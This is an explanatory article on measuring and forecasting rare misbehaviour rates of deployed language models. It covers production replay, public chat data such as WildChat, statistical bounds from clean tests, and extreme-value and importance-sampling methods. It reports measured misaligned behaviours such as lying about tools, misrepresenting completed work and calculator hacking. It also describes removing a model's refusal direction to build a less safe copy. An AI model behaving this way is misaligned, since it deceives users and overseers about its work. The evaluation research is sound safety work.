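A developer who wants to know how much error would remain under ideal conditions could use any of four measurements as an estimate.

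**Counting noise** is the simplest source of error. Suppose a behaviour has a true rate of 5 per 100,000 and the developer grades one reply in each of 200,000 conversations. The expected count is 10, but chance alone can put the observed count anywhere from about 4 to 17. The measured rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 8.5 per 100,000, so a forecaster who knew the true rate exactly could still appear to be off by 2.5×.

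In practice, the forecast is also based on a count. If the forecast and the outcome rest on $k_1$ and $k_2$ cases and the true rates are equal, the ratio of the measured rates falls within this range about 90% of the time, according to the formula in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card:

$$e^{\pm 1.645\sqrt{1/k_1 + 1/k_2}}$$

With 10 cases on each side, chance can produce an error of up to 2.1×. This maximum falls to 1.26× with 100 cases on each side and 1.08× with 1,000.

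About half of the behaviours measured in GPT-5.4 had rates above 25 per 100,000. At that rate, 200,000 simulated replies would give about 50 cases and 700,000 production replies about 175, so the typical error from counting noise would be 1.1×. The median error was 1.5×, so counting noise explains only a small part of it. Counting noise matters more for the rarest behaviours, and if the 2.5× prefix error belongs to one of them, counting noise may explain some of that error.

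The formula assumes that replies are independent. The developer can check it by splitting the production data randomly in two and comparing the rates. Both halves have the same model, product, weeks and grader, so any gap is due to chance. Each user's conversations should all go in the same half. Otherwise, a user whose conversations repeatedly go wrong would raise the rate in both halves, and the comparison would miss this source of noise. Each half contains only half the cases, so the gap is typically about 1.4 times as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the gap between two full samples. Williams and colleagues do not report this comparison, although it requires only data that OpenAI already has.

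**The change from week to week** also includes real shifts in what users ask. It is closest to the problem a forecaster faces, but the published version includes product changes and noise in the weekly counts as well.

**Same-model replay** is the error floor that OpenAI has measured most often. OpenAI's median error of 1.2× for GPT-5.5 covered only disallowed content, where most errors were small enough to be counting noise. For misaligned behaviour such as lying about tools, the median was 1.5× and several errors were unlikely to be due to chance, so the replay did not closely match the live product there.

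In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) judge forecasts from public conversations against same-model replay, which uses a model's own conversations. They found that 95% of the public-data forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, and that the public-data errors were 1.86 times as large as those from same-model replay. This implies that about one same-model replay in 20 was off by more than a factor of roughly 4 if the 1.86 applies to the logarithm of the error, or roughly 6 if it applies to the error itself.

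| Candidate floor | What it includes | Where it has been measured |
|---|---|---|
| Counting noise | Chance, if replies are independent | Anyone can estimate it from the rates and sample sizes |
| Two random halves | Chance, including users whose replies go wrong together | Not reported for these models |
| Week-to-week change | Chance, changes in requests and changes to the product | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
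| Same-model replay | Chance and flaws in the replay | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 |

Same-model replay only estimates the irreducible error, and the estimate can be too high or too low. It is too high when the replay has flaws that better engineering would remove, which belong to the second, reducible term of the error equation. It is too low when users change, because the replay uses conversations from the new model's own deployment, which nobody has before release.

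The irreducible term contains the counting noise in the production rate and any change in users' conversations that the forecaster couldn't have predicted from $X$. Of the published figures, the prefix error comes closest to measuring that change. But its maximum of 2.5× comes from a single launch, with conversations at least 40 days old and an environment known to be flawed. The error might be smaller with more recent conversations, or larger for a launch that attracts very different users.

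To measure the remainder properly, a developer would need a replay whose same-model errors are no larger than counting noise. It would then need to forecast several launches from the latest available conversations without changing its set-up between them. OpenAI is close to meeting the first condition for disallowed content, but it has not yet met the second because it changed its set-up between April and July 2026.

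## What outside evaluators can forecast from public conversations

OpenAI based its forecasts on private conversations it can't share, so regulators, academics and independent testers can't repeat the forecasts. Williams and colleagues concede that the strongest evidence about how a model will behave in use comes from data only developers hold. They also tested how much accuracy an evaluator would lose by replaying public conversations instead.

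They used WildChat, a public collection of about one million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected these between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering people free access to chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Users didn't need an account. The conversations came from about 205,000 internet addresses and were in 68 languages.

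### Whose conversations they are

WildChat's users were probably not typical. Zhao and colleagues ran the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and people shared the link on Reddit. The researchers warn that anonymity may also have attracted users with more toxic requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection. *WildVis* (2024), which maps the topics in both collections, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat users asking for prompts to use in the image generator Midjourney.

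*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later, larger version of WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% to 49% of tasks in Copilot over six months of 2024. In WildChat, they fell from 32% to 17% between March 2023 and August 2024, while text generation rose from 23% to 55%. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat over-represents heavy, skilled users and does not represent typical use. But Copilot is part of a search engine, so some of the difference may arise because its users are unusual too.

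The conversations are also old and short. Sheahan and Carroll found that about two thirds of the conversations in their WildChat sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues made their forecasts by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Sheahan and Carroll's companion post adds two models, so its figures differ from the paper's.

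| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, o3 and GPT-5 |
| Overall error | 2.44× on average | 95% of forecasts within 11× (1.04 orders of magnitude) |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 within each behaviour |
| Average error for misaligned behaviour | 2.5× | 3.6× |
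| The same, with the model's reasoning hidden from the grader | 3.1× | 4.0× |

In the paper, forecasts from WildChat's public conversations were off by an average of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent private conversations. If a behaviour's true rate is 50 per 100,000, an error of 2.44× gives a forecast of about 20 or 122, and an error of 1.75× gives about 29 or 88. Public conversations therefore give a rough idea of how common a behaviour is. They are less useful for telling which of two models is safer, where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

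Assuming that behaviour rates stay the same might be more accurate than forecasting from WildChat. If OpenAI had published GPT-5.2's production rates before it released GPT-5.4, outsiders could have used them as a forecast, with an average error of 1.8× across the 20 behaviours (a geometric mean, as the published averages appear to be). The average error with WildChat was 2.44×, but the comparison is rough because that figure covers three launches. Still, a table of production rates published after each release could help outside forecasters at least as much as a public dataset, without exposing anyone's conversations. They would have to trust the developer's table, however, and could not use it to foresee a new behaviour.

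When GPT-5.1 replied to WildChat conversations, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in production. The behaviour was new, since the models in the original conversations did not do it.

OpenAI's researchers also had advantages that an outsider would lack. They used the same safety systems for the WildChat replies as for production traffic, and the same graders for the forecasts and the outcomes. An outsider would have to write new graders and call the model through an API (a programming interface), which may lack the chatbot's system prompt and safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, because its conversations were with older OpenAI models.

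### Agents and tools

Sheahan and Carroll single out six behaviours as the most closely tied to agents and tools, including lying about tools, claiming to work in the background and misrepresenting completed work. They report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others.

That figure probably comes from a few very large errors. A multiplicative error is never below 1×, so if the comparison uses ordinary averages, the six behaviours must have an average error of at least 37×. Yet 95% of all the forecasts were within 11×. Both can be true only if a few forecasts were off by a factor of a hundred or more.

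WildChat's users talked to plain chatbots, so few of their conversations involve long tasks with tools. The production data also came from ChatGPT, where such tasks are less common than in a coding agent. WildChat may be an even weaker guide to how coding agents behave, but this test can't measure how much weaker.

### Grading without the model's reasoning

OpenAI's graders normally read a model's chain of thought when checking for misaligned behaviour, but not when checking for disallowed content. Outside evaluators generally can't see it. In the paper, hiding it from the grader raised the average error from 2.5× to 3.1×. The difference was not statistically significant ($p$ = 0.115), but the test covered few behaviours and could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

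The loss depends on the behaviour. In the companion post, the error roughly tripled for "concealed uncertainty", in which a model presents uncertain information as certain. A grader that sees only a confident answer often can't tell whether the model was uncertain.

Hiding the reasoning may also reduce the grader's accuracy more than these averages show. If a grader misses half of the real cases and wrongly flags the same number of harmless replies, the measured rate doesn't change. The published comparison covers only rates, so it doesn't show whether the grader still flagged the right replies.

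### Ranking models from several laboratories

Developers can't share private conversations with each other, so public conversations are also useful for comparing models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories. They asked the judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They did not give it a list of behaviours because companies have different rules about disallowed content.

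Sheahan and Carroll compared the ranking with scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had published the scores in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). For the 11 models in both sets, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both. Some points on Leike's chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll identified those models by release date.

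Such close agreement is surprising because Petri puts models in invented high-stakes situations, while WildChat consists mainly of everyday requests. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is right. One is that replies to everyday requests reflect a general tendency that also affects how a model behaves when the stakes are high. The other is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary failures, such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence that WildChat can predict rare and serious misconduct.

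Release dates could also explain part of the agreement. Scores on both measures tended to improve over time, so both would rank newer models above older ones even if the measures had little else in common. Comparing models released at about the same time would be a stricter test.

OpenAI's judge was also grading OpenAI's own models. It wasn't told which model wrote each reply, but it may favour replies that follow OpenAI's policies, a problem Sheahan and Carroll call "marking its own homework". When they repeated the test with o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order, so the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

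The match with Petri is better evidence against a strong bias, because the scores from a judge that heavily favoured OpenAI's models would probably have differed from Anthropic's. Developers also don't always favour their own models. In tests before GPT-5's release, Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models.

### Weighting failures by how often people make the request

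Replaying conversations takes a lot of computing. Evaluators can use less computing if they use public conversations only to estimate how often people make each kind of request, and then weight existing benchmark results by those frequencies. If $q_k$ is the share of requests of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is how often the model fails on them, the overall failure rate is $\sum_k q_k f_k$.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, calculate this separately for each kind of request:

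$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence in real use}$$

Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on a benchmark called AIR 2024 and the share of WildChat messages flagged in each category:

| Kind of request | Benchmark failure rate | Share of WildChat messages | Expected failures per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
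| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

(These figures follow the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two categories.)

On the benchmark, the model's failure rates for sexual content and for violence and extremism are similar. After weighting, sexual content accounts for nearly ten times as many expected failures, because people ask for it much more often.

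Weighting can change the ranking of models, although Yu and colleagues say it preserves it. The ranking stays the same within a category, where every model's failure rate is multiplied by the same number, but it can change when the categories are added up. Across these four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85% of requests on average and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 refuses 83%, but Opus refuses fewer sexual requests. If the categories don't overlap, the expected total is about 2,000 failures per 100,000 messages for Opus and about 1,370 for Llama.

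The results depend heavily on where the prevalence figures come from. Zhao and colleagues also report figures for ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Only 0.08% of its messages were flagged as sexual and 0.06% as violent. With those figures, Haiku's expected failures for sexual content fall from 1,150 to about 16 per 100,000, and the gap between sexual content and violence shrinks from nearly tenfold to less than twofold. Neither collection is representative, so an outsider can't tell which estimate is closer to real use.

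The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on benchmark prompts of the same kind. Benchmark prompts may be much more extreme than the messages a moderation tool flags, and a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. Yu and colleagues acknowledge WildChat's sampling bias and present the calculation as an illustration, not a precise estimate of risk.

Estimating the total number of failures also requires weighting by the number of users. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. They estimate that ChatGPT has about 20 times as many teenage users as Claude, so the same failure rate would affect about 20 times as many conversations.

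### Is the tested model the one people use?

A forecast is of little use if the evaluator tested a different model from the one people are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, audits the public documents of seven developers and six hosts (companies that run models on their own servers for customers). None of these 13 providers gives outsiders enough information to link a published safety evaluation to the system being served.

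To make that link, a provider would have to name the exact version it evaluated and show which version produced each API reply. It would also have to explain which changes lead to a new evaluation or limit what the old one covers. In the paper's tests, behaviour varied with the language of the prompt, over time, and between services offering the same model, DeepSeek V3. Without this information from the provider, an outsider can't tell what caused these differences.

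*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports a similar result for nine developers and shows why outsiders can't reliably match published safety results to the model they call. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names a fixed version that outsiders can call, and even Anthropic gives them no way to verify that an API reply comes from that version. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report doesn't identify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

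An outsider who replays WildChat to predict a chatbot's behaviour usually has to test the model through the API, but none of the seven developers with both an API and a chatbot disclose which dated version the chatbot uses. The evaluator also can't assume that an old result still holds after an update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* argues, with a proof and experiments, that tests of a model's visible replies can't reliably show whether it will stay aligned after it is updated.

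Replicate, one of the hosts in Abraham and Bucknall's study, already solves part of the problem. It identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can check that the version being served is identical to the one tested.

Legal terms are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers either prohibit benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could also rule it out. They propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance.

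## Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

An evaluator can estimate how often a behaviour will occur by counting cases in a test, but only if the test produces some. The most harmful behaviours may be too rare to appear. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of producing it, but a product with 100 million conversations would produce about ten cases.

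### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model answers $n$ prompts without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the probability of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes a clean result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

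The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a medical journal in 1983, in a paper titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

After 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. If the model then has 100 million conversations, that result is consistent with failures in anywhere from zero to 30,000 of them. To lower the bound to 10 failures in 100 million conversations, the tester would need 30 million clean trials.

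The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$, or 60,000 failures in this example.

### How much evidence a clean test gives

The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test. A developer may also want to know how much a clean test should change its opinion of a model. Bandana Kaur (2026) calculates this with likelihood ratios in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the security company APIsec. Red-teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures.

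Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, it has an elevated failure rate $p$. Under the other, it has an acceptable rate $rp$, where $r$ is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result under the elevated rate, divided by its probability under the acceptable rate. For a clean test of $n$ prompts, it is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n$$

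A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of completing 520 prompts without a failure, and a model that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds between the two rates should give the higher one a probability of 44% after a test with no failures. Such a test is therefore weak evidence against the higher rate. Even if the alternative were a model that never fails, the ratio would be 0.59.

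The *evidential ceiling* is Kaur's name for the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds, given a fixed testing budget. For evidence of safety, the best possible result is a clean test that uses the whole budget. Write $\tau$ for the likelihood ratio that a decision-maker requires and $N$ for the largest affordable number of prompts. The ceiling then puts a boundary at a failure rate of about

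$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}$$

Kaur states two theorems about this boundary. A feasible number of clean prompts is enough to reach $\tau$ if the elevated rate $p$ is above $p_{\min}$, but no feasible number is enough if $p$ is below it, however varied the prompts are. With $r = 0$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the boundary is $3/N$, which is the rule of three.

The required ratio depends on what is at stake. If releasing an unsafe model would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, then $\tau$ is 0.01. These are the numbers of clean prompts needed when the acceptable rate is half the elevated one:

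| Required likelihood ratio | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 0.1 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 0.01 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is plenty to detect a failure rate of 1% but far too few to detect one of 0.01%.

With a budget of 100,000 prompts and a required ratio of 0.5, the boundary is about 1.4 per 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer behaviour, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. But Kaur assumed that budget. Williams and colleagues graded replies from about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, and a clean test of that size would lower the boundary to 0.2 per 100,000.

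### When one failure outweighs a clean test

Kaur also asks which result carries more evidence, a clean test or a test with exactly one failure. The likelihood ratio for one failure is

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}$$

The table gives both ratios for 520 prompts with $r = 0.5$. A ratio below 1 favours the lower failure rate, and one above 1 the higher.

| Elevated rate | Clean test | One failure |
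|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

A clean test and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a crossing rate of about $\ln(1/r)/(2n(1-r))$, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. The failure is stronger evidence below that rate and weaker above it. The crossing rate differs from the boundary in the theorems, and is half of $p_{\min}$ when the required ratio $\tau$ equals $r$ and the test uses the whole budget.

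Kaur correctly calculates that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean test provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure, and counts this in favour of benchmarks. But at that rate both results favour the safer hypothesis, because both are fewer than the roughly five failures a model with a 1% failure rate should produce in 520 prompts. The two results favour different hypotheses only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, which is twice the crossing rate.

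Recalculating the paper's main figures gives the same results. But its claim that benchmarks fall short by "three orders of magnitude" for rare harms holds only for the smaller suites at the lowest rate in the table. The 2,100-prompt suite falls short by a factor of about 440 at most.

### What counts as a trial

All these bounds assume independent trials. If the 10,000 prompts were 1,000 requests, each worded ten ways, and the model always treated the different wordings alike, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.3% instead of 0.03%.

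The unit of counting also has to match the claim. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 harmful prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but reported only the number of prompts, so readers can't work out the failure rate per response, which is the rate users would experience.

Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert to a model, each adapted to the last reply, as one trial. One such trial can be strong evidence. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that if dangerous models misbehave on 0.1% of prompts and safe ones on 0.05%.

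A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough, however. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of safe models, one failed attempt gives a ratio of only 0.67, and even five give 0.13. (The percentages in this example are invented, and a table caption in the paper wrongly places this result two orders of magnitude from the 0.11.) To measure the success rate against dangerous models, a tester needs a model known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate. A campaign also tests only whether an attacker can make the model misbehave, not how often it will misbehave with ordinary users.

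A test with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kinds of prompts it included. The model could still fail on every request of a kind that the tester left out. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.06 to the real queries. The benchmark prompts don't represent ordinary use, though they might still resemble real attacks.

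### Extrapolating from the worst test queries

A test with no failures can still be informative if the tester knows how close each query came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, use that information to forecast failures among many more queries than they test.

They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply to it shows the behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly look safe to a tester who asks it once. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger set of queries, in four steps:

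1. Convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
2. Take the ten test queries with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in $N$, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of $N$ queries.

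The straight line comes from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line at high scores. They justify this partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training, so the assumption rests mainly on how well it fits the data.

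For the worst query, the line implies

$$-\ln p_{\text{worst}}(N) = C\,N^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. Every tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\ln p_{\text{worst}}$ by the same factor.

In an invented example with 1,000 test queries, the worst query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability $p$ of 1 in a million, and the worst in the full thousand has 1 in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries reduces $-\ln p$ from 13.8 to 9.2, or to about two thirds of its value. Applying the same factor again gives 6.1 for 10,000 queries, which is a forecast probability of 0.2% for the worst query, and 4.1 for 100,000 queries, which is 1.7%. The tester can therefore predict, without having seen a failure, that someone among the users sending those 100,000 queries will find one that elicits the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

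The forecast depends on only ten queries and is sensitive to small errors in the fit. If the true factor were 0.75 instead of two thirds, the worst of 100,000 queries would have an elicitation probability of 0.6%, a third of the forecast.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, to draw out information about making or handling it. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. For most of this work, they calculated the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which did not require generating any replies.

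The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the worst ten.

Across all the settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Such forecasts are useful for deciding what to investigate, but much less useful for estimating how many incidents to expect.

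The results were better in a smaller experiment that came closer to real misuse. The team sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a keyword from the harmful answer. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst deployed query would be no worse than the worst test query. When the highest elicitation probability rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time. The deployed sets contained at most 10,000 queries, so these forecasts extrapolated over a shorter range.

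They also looked at the chance of at least one failure across all the deployed queries:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure during deployment can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. If each of 100 million independent queries has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a failure, the expected number of failures is ten, and at least one is practically certain.

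The method assumes that deployed queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and the experiments drew both from the same pool. Real attackers change their approach when an attack fails, and users find new applications for a more capable model. The deployments in the study were at most about 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this.

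### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeatedly asking the same question takes a lot of compute, but a test that checks only one answer per request can miss a lot of harmful behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

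Some of those cases may be grading errors. If a grader wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. The grader's error rate seems to be much lower than that on replies from another model, Olmo 3 7B, where it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests. That would be very unlikely if it wrongly flagged more than about two replies in 100,000. Its error rate on Llama's replies could be different.

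To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They make a less safe copy of the model, which produces harmful replies much more often, and correct for the difference. Write $P(x)$ for the probability that the original model gives reply $x$ and $Q(x)$ for the probability that the copy does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ replies from the copy, the estimate is

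$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the copy does so half the time, with the same mix of harmful replies. Each harmful reply from the copy counts as 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002 of a case. In 500 replies from the copy, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is under 5% of that estimate. Equal precision would take 5 million replies from the original, and 500 replies from it would include no harmful ones 95% of the time.

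That is a 10,000-fold saving under perfect conditions. Angell and colleagues report a saving of 10 to 20 times, because a real copy's harmful replies differ from the original's. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly remove that direction to make the copy. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' word probabilities, or let the copy write the first few words and the original finish the reply. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the combination with the lowest estimated variance, then apply it to all of them.

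### When importance sampling fails

The method requires a copy that can produce every reply the original can. Blending in the original's word probabilities guarantees this, but the copy may still produce some harmful replies too rarely.

In the example above, suppose half of the original's harmful replies are of a kind that the copy gives only once in 10,000 attempts. A sample of 500 replies from the copy will miss that kind 95% of the time. The estimate will then be half the true rate, and its small standard error won't reflect the missing replies. In the other 5% of samples, a single reply of that kind counts as half a case and makes the estimate about ten times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate over many samples, even though almost all of them are wrong.

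Grading errors can distort the estimate even more. In this example, the original model refuses almost every time and the copy refuses half the time, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly marks one refusal among the 500 replies as harmful, that refusal counts as much as 10,000 harmful replies and raises the estimate to about 40 times the true rate.

Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request. If a harmful reply has a 1 in 10,000 chance, those samples would contain one on average, and none 37% of the time. The team left out requests whose samples included no harmful replies, so the comparison is a weak check at that probability. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which ordinary sampling can't check.

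The method also needs access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators don't have for most commercial models. The experiments used only single replies from models without a separate reasoning stage. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to reasoning and longer conversations but haven't tested this.

### From one request to many

Even when the estimated probability of a harmful reply to one request is accurate, the probability for a similar request can be very different. Angell and colleagues had Grok 3 reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but it was 19% for one of the rewordings.

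They then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probability among the rest. If $F(t)$ is the share of requests with a probability of at most $t$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a probability above $t$ is $1-F(t)^n$. The predictions were close, but the team split the rewordings at random, so most original requests had versions in both groups. Holding out every version of some requests would have been a stricter test. Unlike Jones and colleagues' method, the calculation also doesn't extrapolate, so it can't predict a probability higher than any in the test.

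The same idea works for choosing which conversations to replay. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations in which misbehaviour seems likely, then correcting the estimate for this oversampling. Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and a filter can pick out the riskiest 1%, which contain 90% of the failures. A million replays from that group would produce about nine failures, compared with an expected 0.1 from a million random replays.

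Failures in the other 99% are still hard to rule out. If a million replays from that group show no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million conversations, about 30 times the true overall rate. Williams and colleagues point out that the filter also can't help if the failure depends on a new tool or ability that doesn't appear in the old conversations.

### Finding misbehaviour that nobody has listed

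All these methods require a tester who knows what to look for. When Williams and colleagues audited GPT-5.4's production traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they had to decide how common a behaviour must be before they could expect to find it. They based this on three assumptions:

- The audit finds every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.
- There are at most ten new behaviours.
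- The chance of missing any behaviour above the threshold should be at most 5%.

Dividing the 5% among ten behaviours leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate $\theta$ at which a behaviour has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times among $N$ replies:

$$\Pr[\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\theta) < 10] = \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.005$$

A behaviour with an expected count of 10 would appear fewer than ten times in 46% of samples. Raising the expected count to 20 reduces this to 0.5%. With about 700,000 conversations and one reply graded in each, the threshold is 20 ÷ 700,000, or 0.00286% of replies.

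The threshold is about one reply in 35,000. A behaviour just below it could occur more than 2,800 times in 100 million replies, and the audit would still not be expected to find it. If the audit had only one behaviour to find and needed only one case to detect it, the rule of three would give a threshold of 0.00043%, nearly seven times lower.

The threshold also applies to an audit conducted after the release. On the same assumptions, a developer who audited 200,000 simulated replies before the release would have a threshold of 10 per 100,000.

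The weakest assumption is that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases. If there were ten such behaviours and it had a 90% chance of finding each, it would miss at least one 65% of the time. Collecting more conversations might not help, because an audit that misclassifies a behaviour as ordinary help could do so every time. The audit could also miss a behaviour with 24 cases if it split them into three varieties of eight, because none would reach ten.

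The audit's one known success, finding calculator hacking, is weak evidence that it would find a behaviour that appears only ten times. Even at the rate measured for GPT-5.4, calculator hacking would appear about 250 times in 700,000 replies. An audit that found only 5% of new behaviours would also have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first try.

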